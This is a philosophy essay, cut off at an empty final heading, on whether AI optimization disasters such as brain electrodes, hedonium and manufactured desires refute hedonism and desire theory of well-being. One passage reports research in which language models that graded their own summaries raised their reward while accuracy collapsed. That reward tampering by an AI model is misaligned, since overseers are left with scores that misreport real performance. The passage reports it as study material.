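# Do Optimization Disasters Refute Theories of Well-Being?

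## The disaster cases and the argument drawn from them

An optimization disaster is an imagined outcome in which a powerful agent, tasked with making people as well off as possible, does something most people find horrifying. In the best-known example, a machine puts electrodes into every human brain and keeps everyone in constant pleasure. Moral philosophers use such cases as objections to theories of well-being, while writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use them as warnings about the instructions people might give a very capable system. Both groups agree that something has gone wrong, but they disagree about what.

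Well-being, or welfare, is what is good in itself for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes it from other kinds of value using the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good *for* the painting. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families.

Hedonism is the theory that well-being consists only in pleasure and the absence of pain. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, held its simplest form, on which a pleasure counts for more the longer it lasts and the more intense it is. John Stuart Mill added quality, and thought the pleasure of reading Shakespeare was worth more than any amount of basic animal pleasure. Critics have long doubted that Mill's view is still hedonism, since a "higher" pleasure seems to be better because of something other than its pleasantness. Bentham's version matters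 most for the disaster cases, because an agent working from it would try only to make pleasure longer and more intense, and electrodes in the brain look like a good way to do both.

According to desire theory, well-being consists in getting what one wants. The desired thing has to happen, so someone who longs to write a great novel and only hallucinates writing one has not got what they wanted. The theory owes much of its standing to economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and turned to preferences, which people reveal in their choices. On a summative version, a life goes better the more fulfilled desires it contains. Other versions give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, or are based on what a person would want if fully informed.

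According to objective list theory, certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Some objective list theorists, called perfectionists, think these things are good because they perfect human nature. Critics usually complain that the theory is elitist. Some philosophers respond with a hybrid theory, on which the listed goods benefit people only when people also enjoy or want them. Others put autonomy on the list. On that view, a machine that rewired people without asking would deprive them of a good.

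### The cases

The electrode case began with an experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner at McGill University in Montreal in the early 1950s. They meant to stimulate a part of the rat brain that researchers linked to arousal. According to McGill University's *Remembering Peter M. Milner (1919–2018)*, the first electrode ended up by mistake in the septal area, towards the front of the brain, and the rat kept going back to the spot in its cage where it had received the current.

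In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) followed up this accident with an experiment that let rats deliver the current to their own brains by pressing a lever. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, during the first three hours each press sent current through the electrode, and during the next thirty minutes the lever did nothing. The experimenters measured the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once.

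The 15 rats had electrodes at different sites in the brain, and their responses varied greatly by site. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes for psychology students, reports that the four rats with septal electrodes responded for 75 to 92 per cent of the time with the current on and 6 to 21 per cent with it off. A rat with an electrode in the corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain, responded for 6 per cent of the time with the current on and 3 per cent with it off. Two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate, a relay for hearing, never pressed while the current was on but pressed 21 to 31 per cent of the time once it was off, which suggests that the stimulation was unpleasant. Four septal rats are a small group, but Olds and Milner had reason to call the reward's control over those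 animals "extreme".

Later work strengthened the finding. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported that a rat with no reward pressed the pedal about 25 times in its first hour and five times an hour or fewer after that, while rates with the best electrode placements reached 7,000 an hour. Rats crossed a grid that shocked their feet to reach a second lever, and they endured far more pain for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would for a meal. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and began again at the same rate.

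Retellings tend to exaggerate this. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), writes that self-stimulation displaced all interest in sleep, food and water and led to early death. But Olds's rat did sleep, and rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down sharply when they had the lever all day. One that would press 1,000 times in a single hour pressed only 1,000 times in 24 hours. According to the review *Dopamine and Beyond*, though, rats will pursue the stimulation ahead of food and water. The philosophical case puts humans in the same arrangement, with a machine that feeds them and keeps the current on.

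In a case aimed at desire theory, the machine leaves the world more or less as it is and gives everyone manufactured desires, chosen because they are easy to satisfy. People might want the sun to rise, or want the room to contain an even number of chairs, in which case the machine can add a chair if needed. The reasoning behind the case, as Yampolskiy gives it, is that if nothing outside us validates our values, then changing them to fit the world is as good as changing the world to fit them, and a machine could make people perfectly content with the universe as it stands. Derek Parfit's example of a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a daily craving for itself is an earlier, similar case.

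The two remaining cases contain no ordinary people. If pleasure is what counts, human bodies are an inefficient way to produce it, so a machine might break up planets, people included, and use the material to build an immense number of tiny minds, each just complex enough to feel pleasure. Some writers call the resulting material hedonium. In the other case, a machine that has learned to recognise human happiness by smiles fills the universe with smiling faces, perhaps microscopic ones, with no minds behind them. This story grew out of an exchange in the 2000s between Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hibbard, a computer scientist, had proposed training machines to recognise happiness in faces and voices. Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, replied that a machine trained this way might be satisfied by tiny pictures of smiles.

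### Two senses of wireheading

People often call the electrode case "wireheading", which in people and animals means producing pleasure by stimulating the brain directly. In AI, it means that a system tampers with its own reward signal, the number that training pushes it to raise. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trace the AI sense back to Olds and Milner's rats and distinguish it from the wider category of reward hacking, which also includes exploiting a badly chosen measure without interfering with the measurement.

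Africa and Ting argue that a system will tamper with its reward when it can. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, tampering earns 1 at every step, and honest work earns at most *r*, which is below 1. A system that works honestly for one step can do no better afterwards than tamper, so it ends up at least 1 − *r* behind a system that always tampers, however much weight it gives to the future. They then tested the argument on small language models. When a model's own grade for its summaries served as its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the accuracy of the summaries was near 0.05. When an outside measure set the reward, both were about 0.20.

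Nobody's brain changes in that experiment, and nobody becomes better off. There is also no reason to think the model enjoyed it, since Yampolskiy knows of no approach that would make a computer feel pleasure in the human sense. In the electrode case, the machine leaves its own reward signal alone and alters human beings, who supposedly do feel pleasure. A machine can also corrupt its reward by altering people, for example by making them always approve when its reward comes from their approval. Even then, whether the machine has corrupted its reward is a separate question from whether the altered people are well off, which depends on a theory of well-being.

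### Six premises

Let X be what well-being consists of according to the theory being criticized, such as pleasure for hedonists or fulfilled desires for desire theorists. The argument that the disaster refutes the theory has six premises.

1. Theory: well-being is X.
2. Welfarism: how good an outcome is depends only on the well-being of those in it, added up across beings.
3. Maximizing: what is good is a quantity, and one should bring about as much of it as possible.
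4. Target: the quantity that the system raises is X itself.
5. Facts: the cheapest way to raise X is this outcome.
6. Judgement: this outcome is bad, and nobody should bring it about.

These claims cannot all be true. Given the theory and welfarism, the value of an outcome is just the sum of the amounts of X that each being has, *x*₁ + *x*₂ + …. Given the facts, a fixed stock of resources yields the largest sum when the system uses it for electrodes, or for tiny pleased minds. Maximizing then implies that the system should do this, which contradicts the judgement that it should not.

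The target premise supports the connection that the facts premise makes between X and the disaster. What a powerful machine ends up doing is evidence about the most efficient way to raise X only if the machine was raising X. If it was raising a proxy, a target used in place of the thing one cares about, its behaviour shows the most efficient way to raise the proxy.

The judgement claims both that the outcome is worse than the alternatives and that nobody should bring it about. The first claim alone conflicts with the theory, welfarism and the facts taken together, and giving up the duty to maximize would not remove the conflict. Someone who blames maximizing must therefore rely on the second claim or deny that goodness is a sum.

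So the disaster shows that at least one of the six is false, but not which one. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem made the same point about experiments in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). To derive a testable prediction from a hypothesis, a physicist always needs other assumptions, about the instruments and about further laws. If the prediction fails, the physicist learns only that something in the whole group is wrong. Duhem's example was Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. Newton's followers had derived from it that light travels faster in water than in air. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that it travels slower, and many physicists concluded that the projectile theory was false. Duhem replied that Foucault had refuted only the set of propositions behind the prediction as a whole, so a physicist could in principle keep the projectiles and change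 something else.

Duhem still thought that some assumptions were more doubtful than others, and that physicists could not go on protecting a favourite forever. Logic does not settle which assumption to give up, so they have to use good sense. The same is true of disaster cases, but the decision is harder. Foucault had a measurement, whereas a disaster case relies on a judgement about an imagined world, and that judgement is itself one of the things that could be wrong.

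Three replies to the argument will need the most discussion. On the theory diagnosis, a disaster shows that the theory of well-being is false. On the maximizing diagnosis, it shows that maximizing is the wrong way to respond to what is good. On the target diagnosis, the disaster came from a target that was not what the theory names. One can also deny welfarism, the facts or the judgement. More than one premise may be false, so a person can accept several of these replies. For example, hedonism might be mistaken and the machine might also have had the wrong target.

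### The electrode case, premise by premise

Suppose X is pleasure and the machine has wired everyone up. A critic of the theory that well-being is pleasure grants that these people have as much pleasure as a person could have, but denies that their lives are going well, because they have lost their friends and projects and no longer know anything about the world. The most famous version of this objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences they liked while they lay plugged in.

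Denying welfarism can sound almost the same as denying hedonism. Yampolskiy quotes an anonymous writer who objects that a civilization of blissful wireheads would have "no art, love, scientific discovery". That may mean that the absence of love is bad for the people who no longer love anyone, which is an objection to hedonism. Or it may mean that a world without art and discovery is worse even if nobody in it is worse off. A hedonist about well-being can agree with that by holding that well-being is not the only thing that makes outcomes good. A third possibility is to keep well-being as the only value and object to summing it across individuals. This objection has little force in the electrode case, since everyone there fares equally well. It is stronger in the case of the tiny pleased minds, where the sum of a vast number of small pleasures outweighs everything humanity would lose.

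Those who blame maximizing can accept that both the pleasure and the electrodes may be good. Yampolskiy mentions arguments that direct stimulation could help people with depression, and few would call such a treatment a disaster. On this view, the disaster arises when an agent tries to increase pleasure without limit and lets nothing else constrain it.

The target diagnosis starts from the fact that Olds and Milner measured lever presses, not pleasure. A machine built to raise the rate of pressing, or the activity of the cells around an electrode, would be optimizing a proxy for pleasure, and possibly a bad one. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, distinguishes "wanting", the pull that a reward exerts on behaviour, from "liking", the pleasure it gives. In Berridge's laboratory, an electrode that promoted the release of dopamine made rats want intensely to eat,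 but their faces showed no more enjoyment of the taste than before. Berridge thinks that the classic reward electrodes may have produced little pleasure despite all the pressing they provoked. If so, a machine that wired people up in the same way would leave them craving more current but enjoying very little, which is not an outcome hedonism recommends.

The same evidence bears on the factual question of whether a machine that really does raise pleasure would end up using electrodes. It might not. But Berridge also describes small "hedonic hotspots" in the rat brain where injections of certain drugs double or triple the signs of liking, and a capable machine could use those instead. It might also switch from human brains to tiny pleased minds that produce pleasure more efficiently. It is therefore fairly easy to deny that the machine would use electrodes, but much harder to argue that no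 repugnant outcome would be the most efficient source of pleasure. The most promising argument for this broader claim is what philosophers call the paradox of hedonism: people get more pleasure from reading or playing games when they are absorbed in the activity than when they are aiming at pleasure. This might not hold if a machine could redesign the brain.

One can still deny the judgement and say that the wired world is good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the hedonist's strongest reply is to admit that the common-sense reaction is compelling and then explain why we have it. On this account, people who believe that their activities matter apart from the pleasure in them probably get more pleasure as a result, so hedonism gives us a reason to hold that belief whether or not it is true. Yampolskiy adds an economic explanation, that we disapprove of people who go straight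 for the reward because they stop producing anything for the rest of us. That objection no longer applies once machines do all the work. These explanations can weaken the judgement's authority, but they don't show that it is false, since a useful belief can also be true.

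## The view that the theory is false: the case of pleasure

The electrode case is a poor test of hedonism because so much else about it is horrifying. The machine wires people up without asking them and ends human history. Someone who recoils from this may have no firm view about whether the wired people are faring well. A critic of hedonism needs a case that keeps the pleasure without these horrifying features.

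The experience machine, from the American philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is such a case. Nozick imagined "superduper neuropsychologists" who could stimulate the brain of a person floating in a tank so that the person would think they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Users would choose their experiences in advance and then forget that they were in the tank. Nozick asked whether readers would plug in for life, and expected them to refuse.

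Nozick's machine also delivers the felt pleasures of love and discovery, so a hedonist cannot dismiss it, as they might dismiss the electrodes, for delivering a single crude pleasure. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, adds that the case threatens not only hedonism but "experientialism" more broadly, meaning any theory on which only mental states are good in themselves for a person. Every such theory seems to imply that a perfect machine could give someone the best possible life.

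Nozick revised the experience machine case in *The Examined Life* (1989). Users now enter the machine permanently, instead of coming out every two years to choose their next experiences. Friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and anyone may use one, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others. Nozick also made the question more exact. A life in the machine might well be better than a life of torture, so he asked whether it would be the best life or tied for best.

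Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, reduces the argument to two premises. Plugging in would not be best for a person, but it would be if hedonism were true. So hedonism is false. Bramble shows that Nozick held contact with reality to be important whether or not we want it, a claim that is as awkward for desire theory as for hedonism. Some critics therefore misread Nozick when they take him to argue that the machine is bad for us because we do not want it, which would assume from the start that well-being depends on desires. The question of whether we would plug in serves only to prompt the judgement that life in the machine would not be the best life. Nozick expected readers to find this judgement obvious, and most philosophers did. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Experience Machine*, Dan Weijers listed 28 scholars who had written that the case refutes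 hedonism.

### Two lives that feel the same

Asking people what they would choose is an indirect way of finding out what is good for them, because people want things besides their own good. A parent might refuse the machine because they want to keep knowing what happens to their children, even if knowing did the parent no good. Hawkins gives a similar reason for refusing. A critic who counts only self-interested reasons already needs a theory of well-being to identify them, and the right theory is what is in dispute.

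Hawkins therefore prefers a comparison from Roger Crisp, an Oxford philosopher who defends hedonism. Molly and Polly are twins. Molly lives a long, rich life in the real world and dies at 100. At birth, scientists put Polly in a machine where her experiences match Molly's moment for moment, and she too dies content at 100 without learning the truth. Both lives are over, so nobody has to decide whether to plug in or trust that the machine will keep working. The question is whether one twin had a better life than the other.

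Lin (2015) uses a comparison of this kind against hedonism in *How to Use the Experience Machine*. His argument is that Molly's life was better for her than Polly's was for Polly, that this would not be so if hedonism were true, and that hedonism is therefore false.

This argument uses only the first of the six premises behind the electrode case, the theory itself, together with a new judgement about how well two people fared. It does not need welfarism, because nobody adds up well-being across people or ranks whole outcomes. It does not involve maximizing, because no agent is trying to bring about as much of anything as possible. The case stipulates that the twins feel exactly the same pleasures, so nobody can reply that the machine was raising the wrong quantity. Hedonism implies that the twins fared equally well whether both lives were blissful or both were mildly pleasant, so the judgement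 does not depend on our reactions to enormous quantities. If Molly really did have the better life, hedonism is false, and neither a gentler decision rule nor a more accurate target would change that.

Shelly Kagan gives a more everyday example, a businessman who dies believing that his family loved him and his community respected him, when all of them were using him. A hedonist has to say that he fared exactly as well as a man whose life felt the same and whose family did love him.

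However, the twins argument alone doesn't show that the electrode world is bad for its inhabitants. If the argument works, something besides experience is good for people, but it might be only slightly good. Someone could hold that Molly's life was a little better than Polly's, and that giving Polly much more pleasure would have outweighed the difference. Hedonism would then be false, but the wired people might still be better off than we are. A critic who calls the electrode world a disaster for its inhabitants has to add that what they lost was worth more to them than the pleasure they gained.

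The argument also leaves open what Molly had that Polly lacked. Hawkins distinguishes two answers. Molly's life may have been better because the things she wanted really happened, such as a trip to Japan that Polly only seemed to take, or because she knew the truth about her life. The wired people know almost nothing, so their lives go badly on the second answer, but they may go well on the first if the machine has left them with no desire except for more current.

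### Where the judgement comes from

Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, accepts that nearly everyone recoils from Nozick's machine but denies that this refutes hedonism. "Reality matters to us" may mean that we care about reality or that it is good for us, and Nozick needs some way to get from the first to the second. Silverstein argues that even a nearly universal desire for something for its own sake is unreliable evidence that the thing is good for us. If tobacco companies had made cigarettes so addictive that almost everyone wanted to smoke, got no enjoyment from it, and refused a cure, smoking would still not be good for these people.

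Silverstein then explains why we care about reality, drawing on Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. When an activity makes us happy, we come to want it, and eventually we want it for its own sake. A student may take up philosophy because it is enjoyable and later keep at it through stretches when it is not. In the same way, we learn that deception nearly always ends in suffering, and we come to want the truth for its own sake. Meanwhile, the desire for happiness itself grows weaker, because pursuing happiness directly tends to fail (the paradox of hedonism). These attitudes usually serve our happiness, and we bring them to the experience machine. But the machine is a rare case in which deception causes no suffering and pursuing happiness directly works. Silverstein concludes that our lives would be better for us on the machine.

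Silverstein goes further and argues that this history supports hedonism, since every desire ultimately derives from happiness. Lin rejects this inference. Our values may have evolved because they helped our ancestors reproduce, but this does not make our belief that reproduction is good more reliable than our other beliefs about value. Similarly, happiness could be the source of all our desires without being the only thing good for us.

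Crisp, as Bramble summarizes him, offers an evolutionary account of why we value honesty and accomplishment. Early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive, and those who valued accomplishment became better hunters and earned more food and esteem. We inherited these attitudes because they helped people survive and have children, and they would have helped whether or not honesty and accomplishment are good in themselves for anyone. Unlike complaints about the strangeness of plugging in, this account also applies to the twins.

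Bramble, a hedonist, still finds these explanations incomplete. They do not show how my desire for real achievement leads me to judge that real achievement is good for other people. Some people, including Bramble, also judge that plugging in would not be best even though they notice little desire for contact with reality. The hardest challenge is to say which judgements about well-being survive such explanations. If a judgement loses its authority because it helped our ancestors, the judgement that pleasure is good and pain bad is in doubt too, since few attitudes can have been more useful.

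A different explanation is that people are answering the wrong question. Silverstein points out that a life can be admirable, beautiful or worthy of a human being without going well for the person who lives it. Life in a tank lacks these other kinds of value, and we may mistake their absence for a loss of well-being. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer make a similar point about lives that feel the same, since a life like Molly's contributes to the world and a life like Polly's does not. Critics of hedonism can tell us to ignore such matters, but Rawlette argues that stipulations do not always change our intuitions (*What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us*, 2010). Rawlette thinks we would have to fill in the details that make a worry irrelevant, and that we might then feel less hostile to the experience machine.

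Weijers and Nicholls (2018) raise an objection to the twins case in particular, which they call the "freebie problem". Let *h* be the value of the experiences that both twins have. Suppose someone gives a probability *p* to the view that living in reality adds a further amount *v* to a life. For that person, the expected value of Polly's life is *h* and the expected value of Molly's is *h* + *pv*, which is larger whenever *p* is above zero. Even someone who is 95 per cent sure of hedonism should therefore lean towards Molly, because she gets reality without losing any of the value of her experiences, so leaning towards her shows only that the person is not certain of hedonism.

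The objection works well against surveys that ask which life to choose, but less well against the question Lin and Hawkins ask. A careful hedonist can say that the lives were probably equal and that Molly's would be the safer one to pick. Weijers and Nicholls doubt that people separate these two answers in their gut reactions. They also accept that the problem affects many other thought experiments in ethics. That is a serious drawback, because the usual way to find out whether a single thing has value is to hold everything else equal.

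### Whether hedonism recommends the machine at all

Most hedonists accept that plugging into Nozick's experience machine would be best. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, argues that hedonism may not recommend this, because people can experience the full pleasures of love only with someone who loves them. Friends who faked their love, or even skilled actors, would sooner or later say the wrong thing or miss a mood, and the other person would get less pleasure even if they never worked out why. Nobody in the machine loves the user, and if the pleasures of love are intense and varied enough, no amount of other pleasure makes up for missing them.

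The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Nozick stipulated a machine that can produce the felt pleasures of loving and being loved. Bramble answers that plugging in to such a machine would be best, and that our reluctance shouldn't count for much because we can't clearly imagine how it would work. To make the point, Bramble describes a machine that works out every experience you would have had in the real world and gives you exactly those. Bramble thinks plugging in would make no difference to your well-being, but admits that not everyone will agree.

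More important for the electrode case, Bramble's hedonism also holds that a pleasure exactly like one a person has already had adds nothing in itself to how well their life goes as a whole. This seems too strong, since someone who enjoys the same coffee every morning appears to gain a little each time. Bramble replies that many such pleasures are subtly new, and that the rest help us by relaxing or refreshing us. If Bramble is right, even hedonists can say that a lifetime of identical jolts is a poor life. But a capable machine could vary the pleasures, so the view rules out the electrodes more easily than it rules out every repugnant way of producing pleasure.

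### What people say when asked

Several philosophers suspect that people refuse Nozick's machine because of status quo bias, a preference for whatever they already have. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by asking participants to imagine being told that, because of a mix-up, they had been in a machine all along. They could stay connected and forget the conversation, or "go back to your real life" (as reproduced in the McConnell Center's *A response to experience machine*, 2022). Each version was given to 24 students. 87 per cent chose to stay when real life meant a maximum security prison, and 50 per cent when it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

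The second result is more surprising, though it rests on the answers of 24 students. De Brigard attributes it to status quo bias, which would now favour the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, notes that this also limits the experiment, because the design replaces one bias with its opposite. Hawkins adds that the machine life in these stories is an ordinary mixture of good and bad, so we cannot learn from the answers whether a perfect machine life would be best. Leaving would also mean losing everyone the participant had ever known.

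Weijers (2014) tried to build a fairer scenario. Weijers first gave Nozick's original scenario to 79 people, and 16 per cent said they would plug in. About a third of those who refused were ignoring the instructions, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Weijers then described a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and who had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. Participants had to ignore the effects on other people and say what would be "the best thing for Boris to do for himself". Of 82 people, 54.5 per cent chose the machine.

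That is a rise of about 40 percentage points. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) lists the steps separately. Removing irrelevant features from the story raised the share by 16 points, asking about a stranger added 12, and splitting the stranger's past evenly between machine and reality added another 12. Only the last two steps have much to do with the status quo, so attachment to it explains part of the refusal but probably not most of it. Weijers concluded in 2014 that the Boris scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states count.

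Rowland suspected that many who chose the machine for Boris did value reality, but valued the extra pleasure more. To check, Rowland gave 81 people recruited online a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way. Seventy-three (90 per cent) chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this study severely flawed because it gave no option to say that the lives were equally good. Rowland anticipated this objection. Participants explained their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, while most described reality as mattering in itself. Participants who thought the lives equally good should also have split about evenly between the two boxes. This is a fairly good defence, but the freebie problem remains, because Rowland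 still asked which life Boris should choose, and even someone almost convinced of hedonism has a reason to tell him to choose reality.

Later surveys suggest that much of people's resistance to such a machine comes from not wanting to leave particular people, rather than from an attachment to "reality" as such. Weijers asked 140 Americans to imagine that, in 2062, they were offered a permanent place in a machine that would give them experiences "vastly more enjoyable" than their usual ones, and 42 per cent thought they should accept. When 101 others read that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own, the share rose to 68 per cent. People who had recently felt depressed or were interested in virtual reality were more likely to accept, but Weijers tested many variables without correcting for multiple comparisons.

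Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared the experience machine with a pill that produces pleasant experiences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29 per cent of participants chose the machine and 53 per cent the pill, but the pill poses a different question because a person who takes it still perceives the real world. This difference makes the pill useful for judging the electrode case, since the electrodes also produce pleasure directly and without deception. Participants might have been less willing to take the pill if it had also ended everything else in their lives, as the electrodes do.

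These figures support hedonism less than hedonists sometimes suggest. If only pleasure were good for people, and people could see this, nearly everyone should have chosen the vastly more enjoyable life for Boris, but 45 per cent did not. Weijers and Nicholls propose a test in which people rate two finished lives from 1 to 10, a very pleasant one in a machine and a slightly pleasant one in reality. They say it is reasonable to believe that hedonism is false unless the vast majority of acceptable answers favour the machine life. A bare majority like the one for Boris would not meet that standard.

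### Calculations instead of perceptions

The percentages range from under 10 to 87 depending on the story, which is odd if people are answering according to what they take to be good in itself. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, argues that people are instead working out pay-offs and trade-offs for the person in the story. Replacing a prison with Monaco in the story alters the pay-offs, so the answers change although nobody has changed their mind about what is valuable.

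Stevenson connects this with a distinction between a person's doing well and a person's life going well. Someone in the tank may be doing well because they feel wonderful, while their life goes badly because nothing they think they have achieved has happened. A participant who cares about both may find it hard to weigh them. Stevenson is troubled that the surveys offered only two answers, with no "I don't know" option.

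If Stevenson is right, the headline figures for refusals and acceptances are not evidence that reality is good in itself, or that only pleasure is. But people can trade pleasure off against reality only if they see some value in both. Anyone who weighs Boris's pleasure against his contact with reality, as part of what is good for Boris, is not reasoning as a hedonist. Such a trade-off would also explain Rowland's result, since when the pleasures are equal there is nothing to weigh against reality.

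### Accepting the outcome

Some hedonists think that the electrode world, if it contains as much pleasure as people can have, is no disaster for the people in it. One argument for this starts from the experience requirement, the claim that nothing can benefit or harm you unless it affects your experiences. Bramble supports this requirement with the example of Vincent van Gogh, whose enormous fame after death does not seem to have made his life any less unfortunate. This suggests that nothing can benefit the dead. But if fame could benefit living people without affecting their experiences, it is hard to see why it couldn't also benefit the dead. So fame that doesn't affect their experiences does not benefit the living either. The same reasoning implies that people in the electrode world lose nothing by losing their friends, except whatever pleasure those friends would have brought.

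The weak point is the claim about the dead, which some philosophers reject. Bramble concedes that Van Gogh's fame might have benefited him slightly while leaving his life unfortunate overall, and replies only that there seems to be no principled reason for such benefits always to be slight.

How much a hedonist has to accept depends on what else they believe. Silverstein claims only that life on the machine would be better for us, and allows that it might lack beauty or be unworthy of a human being, so someone with his view can still regret the electrode world. A hedonist who is also a welfarist has no grounds for regret, because welfarists think only well-being matters and the wired people have as much of it as possible.

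Silverstein softens the conclusion by citing the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought it useful that we recoil from the machine, and harmless because the example is imaginary and nobody will have to act on it. This is little comfort when we are deciding what to tell a powerful agent that could really wire people up. If our horror is a good guide in ordinary life but a bad one here, a hedonist who is also a welfarist should want the agent to disregard it.

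Other defenders of artificial lives have a different kind of life in mind. Crisp, in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, imagines a shared virtual world where people have friendships and a climber on the virtual Kilimanjaro faces real risks and needs real skill. Crisp doubts that such people are worse off for living in a virtual world, and calls the experience machine a distraction from the old question of whether anything besides pleasure is good for us. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, makes a related point about users of the online world Second Life, who find meaning and fulfilment there. These arguments help defend at least a sociable version of Nozick's machine, but not the electrode world, where people have no friendships and face no challenges like the climber's.

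### Which versions of hedonism are in trouble

Hedonists disagree about what makes one pleasure count for more than another, so the electrodes and the twins are objections to different versions of the theory. Fred Feldman, for example, has proposed a truth-adjusted hedonism, on which a pleasure adds more to well-being if the person is pleased about something true. Polly's pleasures are mostly about things that never happened, so this theory rates Molly's life higher. It seems to do less well with the electrodes, because the wired people are right that they feel good and there is no falsehood to discount.

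| What makes a pleasure count | A lifetime of identical electrode pleasure | Molly and Polly |
|---|---|---|
| Only its length and intensity (Bentham) | The best life, if nothing gives more pleasure | Equal |
| Its quality as well (Mill) | Possibly poor, since the pleasure may be of a low kind | Equal |
| Whether it is new to the person (Bramble) | Poor | Equal |
| Whether it is taken in something true (Feldman) | Apparently no discount | Molly's is better |

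Bentham's version is the most vulnerable because it has to accept both results. Mill's and Bramble's versions can reject the electrode result, but they still imply that the twins fare equally well. A hedonist could reject both results by combining Feldman's adjustment with Mill's or Bramble's, but each adjustment makes the theory look less like hedonism. Critics already doubt that Feldman's version is hedonism, since truth is not a feature of how a pleasure feels. Lin (2014), in *Pluralism About Well-Being*, argues that the versions adjusted to fit the experience machine fail in any case.

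The other three rows depend on whether we can trust the judgement that Molly's life was better. Lin thinks it gives us some reason to reject hedonism but does not settle the matter, which seems about right. The judgement does not rely on strange quantities, and cases like Kagan's businessman prompt a similar one. But conditioning or evolution might explain both judgements, and people may favour Molly to be on the safe side. Bramble finds it obvious that plugging in halfway through life would not be best, but thinks it much more plausible that two lives that feel the same throughout are equally good. Anyone who agrees with Bramble will find the cleaner of the two arguments the less convincing one.

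## The view that the theory is false: the case of manufactured desires

Desire theorists can easily answer the experience machine objection, because people in the tank do not get what they want. But an agent could also leave the world alone and change what people want. In the paper *The Desire Machine*, a minor brain operation makes people want everything that actually happens. Nothing frustrates them, so they have no motive to change anything, and they sink into lethargy. Desire theory seems to imply that the operation was good for them.

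### Parfit's addict

In the best-known objection of this kind, from *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) offers to improve the life of a reader who accepts a summative desire theory by injecting them with an addictive drug. The reader would wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. This desire would be neither pleasant nor painful, but it would become very painful if the reader went an hour without the drug. Parfit would provide ample supplies, so this would never have to happen. The injections would also be neither pleasant nor painful, and the reader would otherwise live as they do now.

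Parfit expects you to decline, and to regret the addiction if he goes ahead anyway. But your regret would be fairly weak, since the only inconvenience is remembering to carry the drug, while your morning desires would be very strong.

A summative theory gives each fulfilled desire a positive number and each frustrated desire a negative one, in proportion to its strength. Suppose an ordinary day scores 5, each morning's craving has a strength of 10, and your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 2. A year without the drug scores 365 × 5 = 1,825. A year with it scores 365 × (5 + 10 − 2) = 4,745. The theory implies that the drug has made your year more than two and a half times as good, although it has added nothing that you enjoy. It also implies that a drug that caused a stronger craving would make the year even better.

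Like the comparison of Molly and Polly, this argument tests the theory alone, since the drug raises exactly the quantity that counts as well-being under the theory. If the addict is no better off, the summative theory is false.

A defender might reply that the cravings do not count, because you would prefer not to have them. Parfit rejects this. People in great pain strongly want not to be in that state, and they would also prefer not to have that desire, since without it the state would not be painful. If unwelcome desires did not count, great pain could not be bad for anyone.

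### Desires about a whole life

Parfit's own remedy is to count only "global" desires, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become an addict, and once addicted you would prefer to stop being one. If only these preferences count, the drug makes your life worse.

In *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone's Life Go Best”* (2020), Chris Heathwood finds the boundary between global and local desires hard to draw. A single morning's injection is a part of your life that you can consider as a whole, so it is unclear why the desire for it is not global. It is also unclear whether global desires should always take priority. Someone with a severe religious upbringing might disapprove of innocent pleasures that they regularly enjoy, and Heathwood thinks they are better off enjoying the pleasures and putting up with the disapproval. His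 *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* adds that animals and people who live in the moment may have no global desires, yet their lives can surely go well or badly.

A harder test involves an agent far more capable than Parfit. Suppose it rewires people so that all they want is to lie still, and then keeps them lying comfortably for the rest of their lives. Parfit's remedy worked because the addict objected both before and after the injection. The rewired people would object only before the rewiring, because the agent can also give them the global desire to spend their whole lives lying still.

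Their earlier preferences might still count. Parfit holds that when we compare two possible lives, we should look at the preferences a person would have in each. If you would be mildly glad to have gone to a party but very glad to have stayed at home with *King Lear*, the evening with *King Lear* is better for you. On this rule, however, the agent only has to make people very glad to be lying still. Another popular remedy is to count only desires that people want to have, but this fails in the same way, because the agent can make people want to want to lie still.

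### Genuine attraction

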